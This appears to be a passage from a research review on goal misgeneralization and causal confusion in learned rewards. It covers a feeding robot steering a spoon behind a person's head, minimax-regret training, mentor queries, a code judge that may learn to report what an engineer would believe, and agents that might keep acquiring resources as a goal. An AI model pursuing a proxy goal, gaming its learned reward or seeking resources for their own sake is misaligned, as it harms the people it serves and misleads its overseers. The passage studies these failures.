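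| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The bad policies scored higher than the good ones under the learned reward, so poor reinforcement learning does not explain the gap. In the feeding task, the bad policy's learned reward was 277 and the good one's was 124, while their true rewards were −27 and 129.

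For the feeding robot, let d be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, negative if the spoon is behind it. The true reward increases as |d| decreases, but the model had learned a reward that increases as d decreases. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, where d is positive and the two rewards rank positions the same way. Both are higher at 5 centimeters than at 20, so new pairs of the same kind could not reveal the mistake. But a policy that minimizes d does not stop at the mouth. The learned reward is higher when the spoon is 10 centimeters behind the mouth than when it is exactly at it, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

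A cloned policy drifts into unfamiliar states by accident, whereas training a policy on a learned reward pushes it toward whatever states the reward model scores highest. If the model overrates some states outside its data, training pushes the policy toward them. Held-out accuracy is therefore an even weaker guarantee for a reward model than for a cloned policy. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with over 99% accuracy sometimes produced poor policies.

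Irrelevant inputs made the shift larger. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's movements. When the reward model also had information about joint angles and speeds, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues added more of this information, and removing all of it helped greatly, which is close to de Haan and colleagues' result with masks. The feeding error is different, because the spoon's position is a true cause of the reward and the model had only learned the wrong formula relating the two.

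The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) discusses the studies by Tien and colleagues and by de Haan and colleagues under the heading of causal confusion. It reports that every way of collecting preferences in Tien and colleagues' study was prone to the problem. Tien and colleagues distinguish their problem from goal misgeneralization, in which the true reward is present throughout training. Their spinning robot, by contrast, competently pursued the reward it received. A system trained on preferences can go wrong when the reward model misidentifies the cause of people's choices, or later, when the policy learns a proxy for the reward model.

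Chen and colleagues built six small tasks to study what they call reward confusion. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a reliable sign of success. But a policy that optimizes a reward for calm water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere. The environment is the same in training and testing, so the policy alone breaks the correlation.

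Their remedy selects its queries carefully, as de Haan and colleagues do when they query an expert. It picks the run whose rank would be most informative about the reward model's weights, then has a person compare that run with others until its place in a sorted list is known. If the list already holds 15 runs, about four comparisons are enough to rank a new one against all of them. In a task with lava, the average return was 17.65 with this method and 8.70 with standard preference learning, using the same number of comparisons. The gain came mainly because the reward model settled on the misleading feature in fewer training runs. The evidence is modest, because each average comes from five training runs.

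### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Putting 2% of the coins in random places worked because it made "go right" fail in some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) studies how to find such levels without knowing the proxy in advance. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy performs badly on the true goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, so there is little pressure to correct a failure that occurs in few of them.

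If the reward for each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could therefore leave this habit in place. The same mouse could lose all of its reward if the cheese is never in the corner after deployment. Accidents were similarly too rare to give Suau and colleagues' agents much incentive to correct their habit.

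The proposed alternative minimizes the worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible one:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected return in level θ and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing levels where this matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret loses at most ε under any mix of the available levels.

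The tests used two mazes with cheese and a version of keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents reliably learned the right goal in two of the tasks only when about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, and in the third when about 1% were, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%. The best method, which also edited levels to make new ones and used the highest possible return in each, was robust in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

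In practice nobody knows the highest possible return, so the method has to estimate it from the best run so far. This worked badly with keys and chests, because high returns rarely happen by chance when chests are scarce. The estimates were unreliable, and the method did worse than ordinary training. If none of the original levels were distinguishing, the method succeeded only when its edits could create some that were.

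Moving the cheese is an intervention, and the adversary looks for the interventions that matter. The proof assumes that developers can train on the levels the adversary finds and that the reward is correct on those levels. The second assumption is doubtful for a reward learned from preferences, because the feeding robot's reward was wrong specifically in the unusual positions.

### Asking a mentor

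An agent might instead notice that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The agent had trained with the coin at the far right, while the mentor, another agent, had trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action.

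Help always improved the results, but when the agent asked because it was unsure which action to take, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. A confused agent need not be uncertain, and this one was confident about running past the coin because running right had always been correct in training. Asking when the observation looked unusual worked better, but asking at random moments worked about as well as that and significantly better than asking when unsure.

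To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained a second network, on levels with random coins, to decide when to ask for help. A version with access to the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version with access only to the first agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's features do not seem to represent the coin. This may not be true of every agent, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see it would have.

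If the coin really is missing from the features, no mask over those features or test based on them could recover the right goal. In their search, De Haan and colleagues request help where differently masked policies disagree, which avoids relying on one policy's confidence, but at least one of those policies still has to use the true cause. Unlike in DAgger, the agent did not learn from the mentor's help, so it would have needed the same help again in the next level.

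### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying problem formally. A training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose that in some other situation, every optimal policy for the second goal does very badly by the first. If training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training situations, it may produce one that competently pursues the second goal in that situation.

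The proof is short, because an agent that pursues the second goal everywhere also behaves optimally in training. It shows only that the failure is possible, and it assumes that training does not favor one such agent over another. Real training does favor some agents over others. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose color over shape far more often than chance, although the rewards favored neither. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict such tendencies from the way an agent was trained, and compares more than 100 training procedures, each on over 250 unfamiliar environments.

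Friedl and colleagues apply their result to a model that judges whether code is correct. If a human engineer labels every training example correctly, the labels fit both "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think". The two rules differ on code whose errors are too subtle for the engineer to notice, and correct feedback in training cannot rule out the second rule. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the result is worse, because every agent that performs optimally will reproduce the engineer's judgments.

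This complements de Haan and colleagues' proposition, which assumes that the learner matches the expert under every setting of the inputs. In the settings that training covers, a learner with the wrong goal can perform as well as one with the right goal.

### Whether the problem is one of capability

Some people expect causal confusion to disappear as systems become more capable. A forum post, *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, argues that confusion and failures outside the training distribution ("OOD") are much more a capability problem than an alignment problem, at least for long-term risk from superintelligence. On this view, a system that badly misunderstood causes would not count as superintelligent. Treating confusion as a capability problem is plausible for the latched car, since anyone would describe its fault as bad driving. The view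 is also compatible with the argument that scaling up training on recordings alone may leave models confused, since those models would not be superintelligent.

The argument is weaker for agents that are wrong about the goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that predicts the reward for those results. Improving the first model should make the agent more competent, but if the second is systematically biased, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The feeding robot is an example, since better control of its arm would only have helped it move the spoon behind the person's head. Friedl and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem, which shows that an agent able to adapt optimally to every change must have learned the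 true causal structure of its environment. They point out that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it does not guarantee that the goal is the intended one.

More capable systems usually train on a wider range of tasks, which should break many accidental correlations. Ngo and colleagues expect some correlations to survive because they hold in most tasks. Acquiring resources, for example, helps with many real tasks, so training could reinforce it as a goal in itself. Like the keys, resources do contribute to success, and an agent could understand exactly how and still keep collecting them after they stopped being useful.
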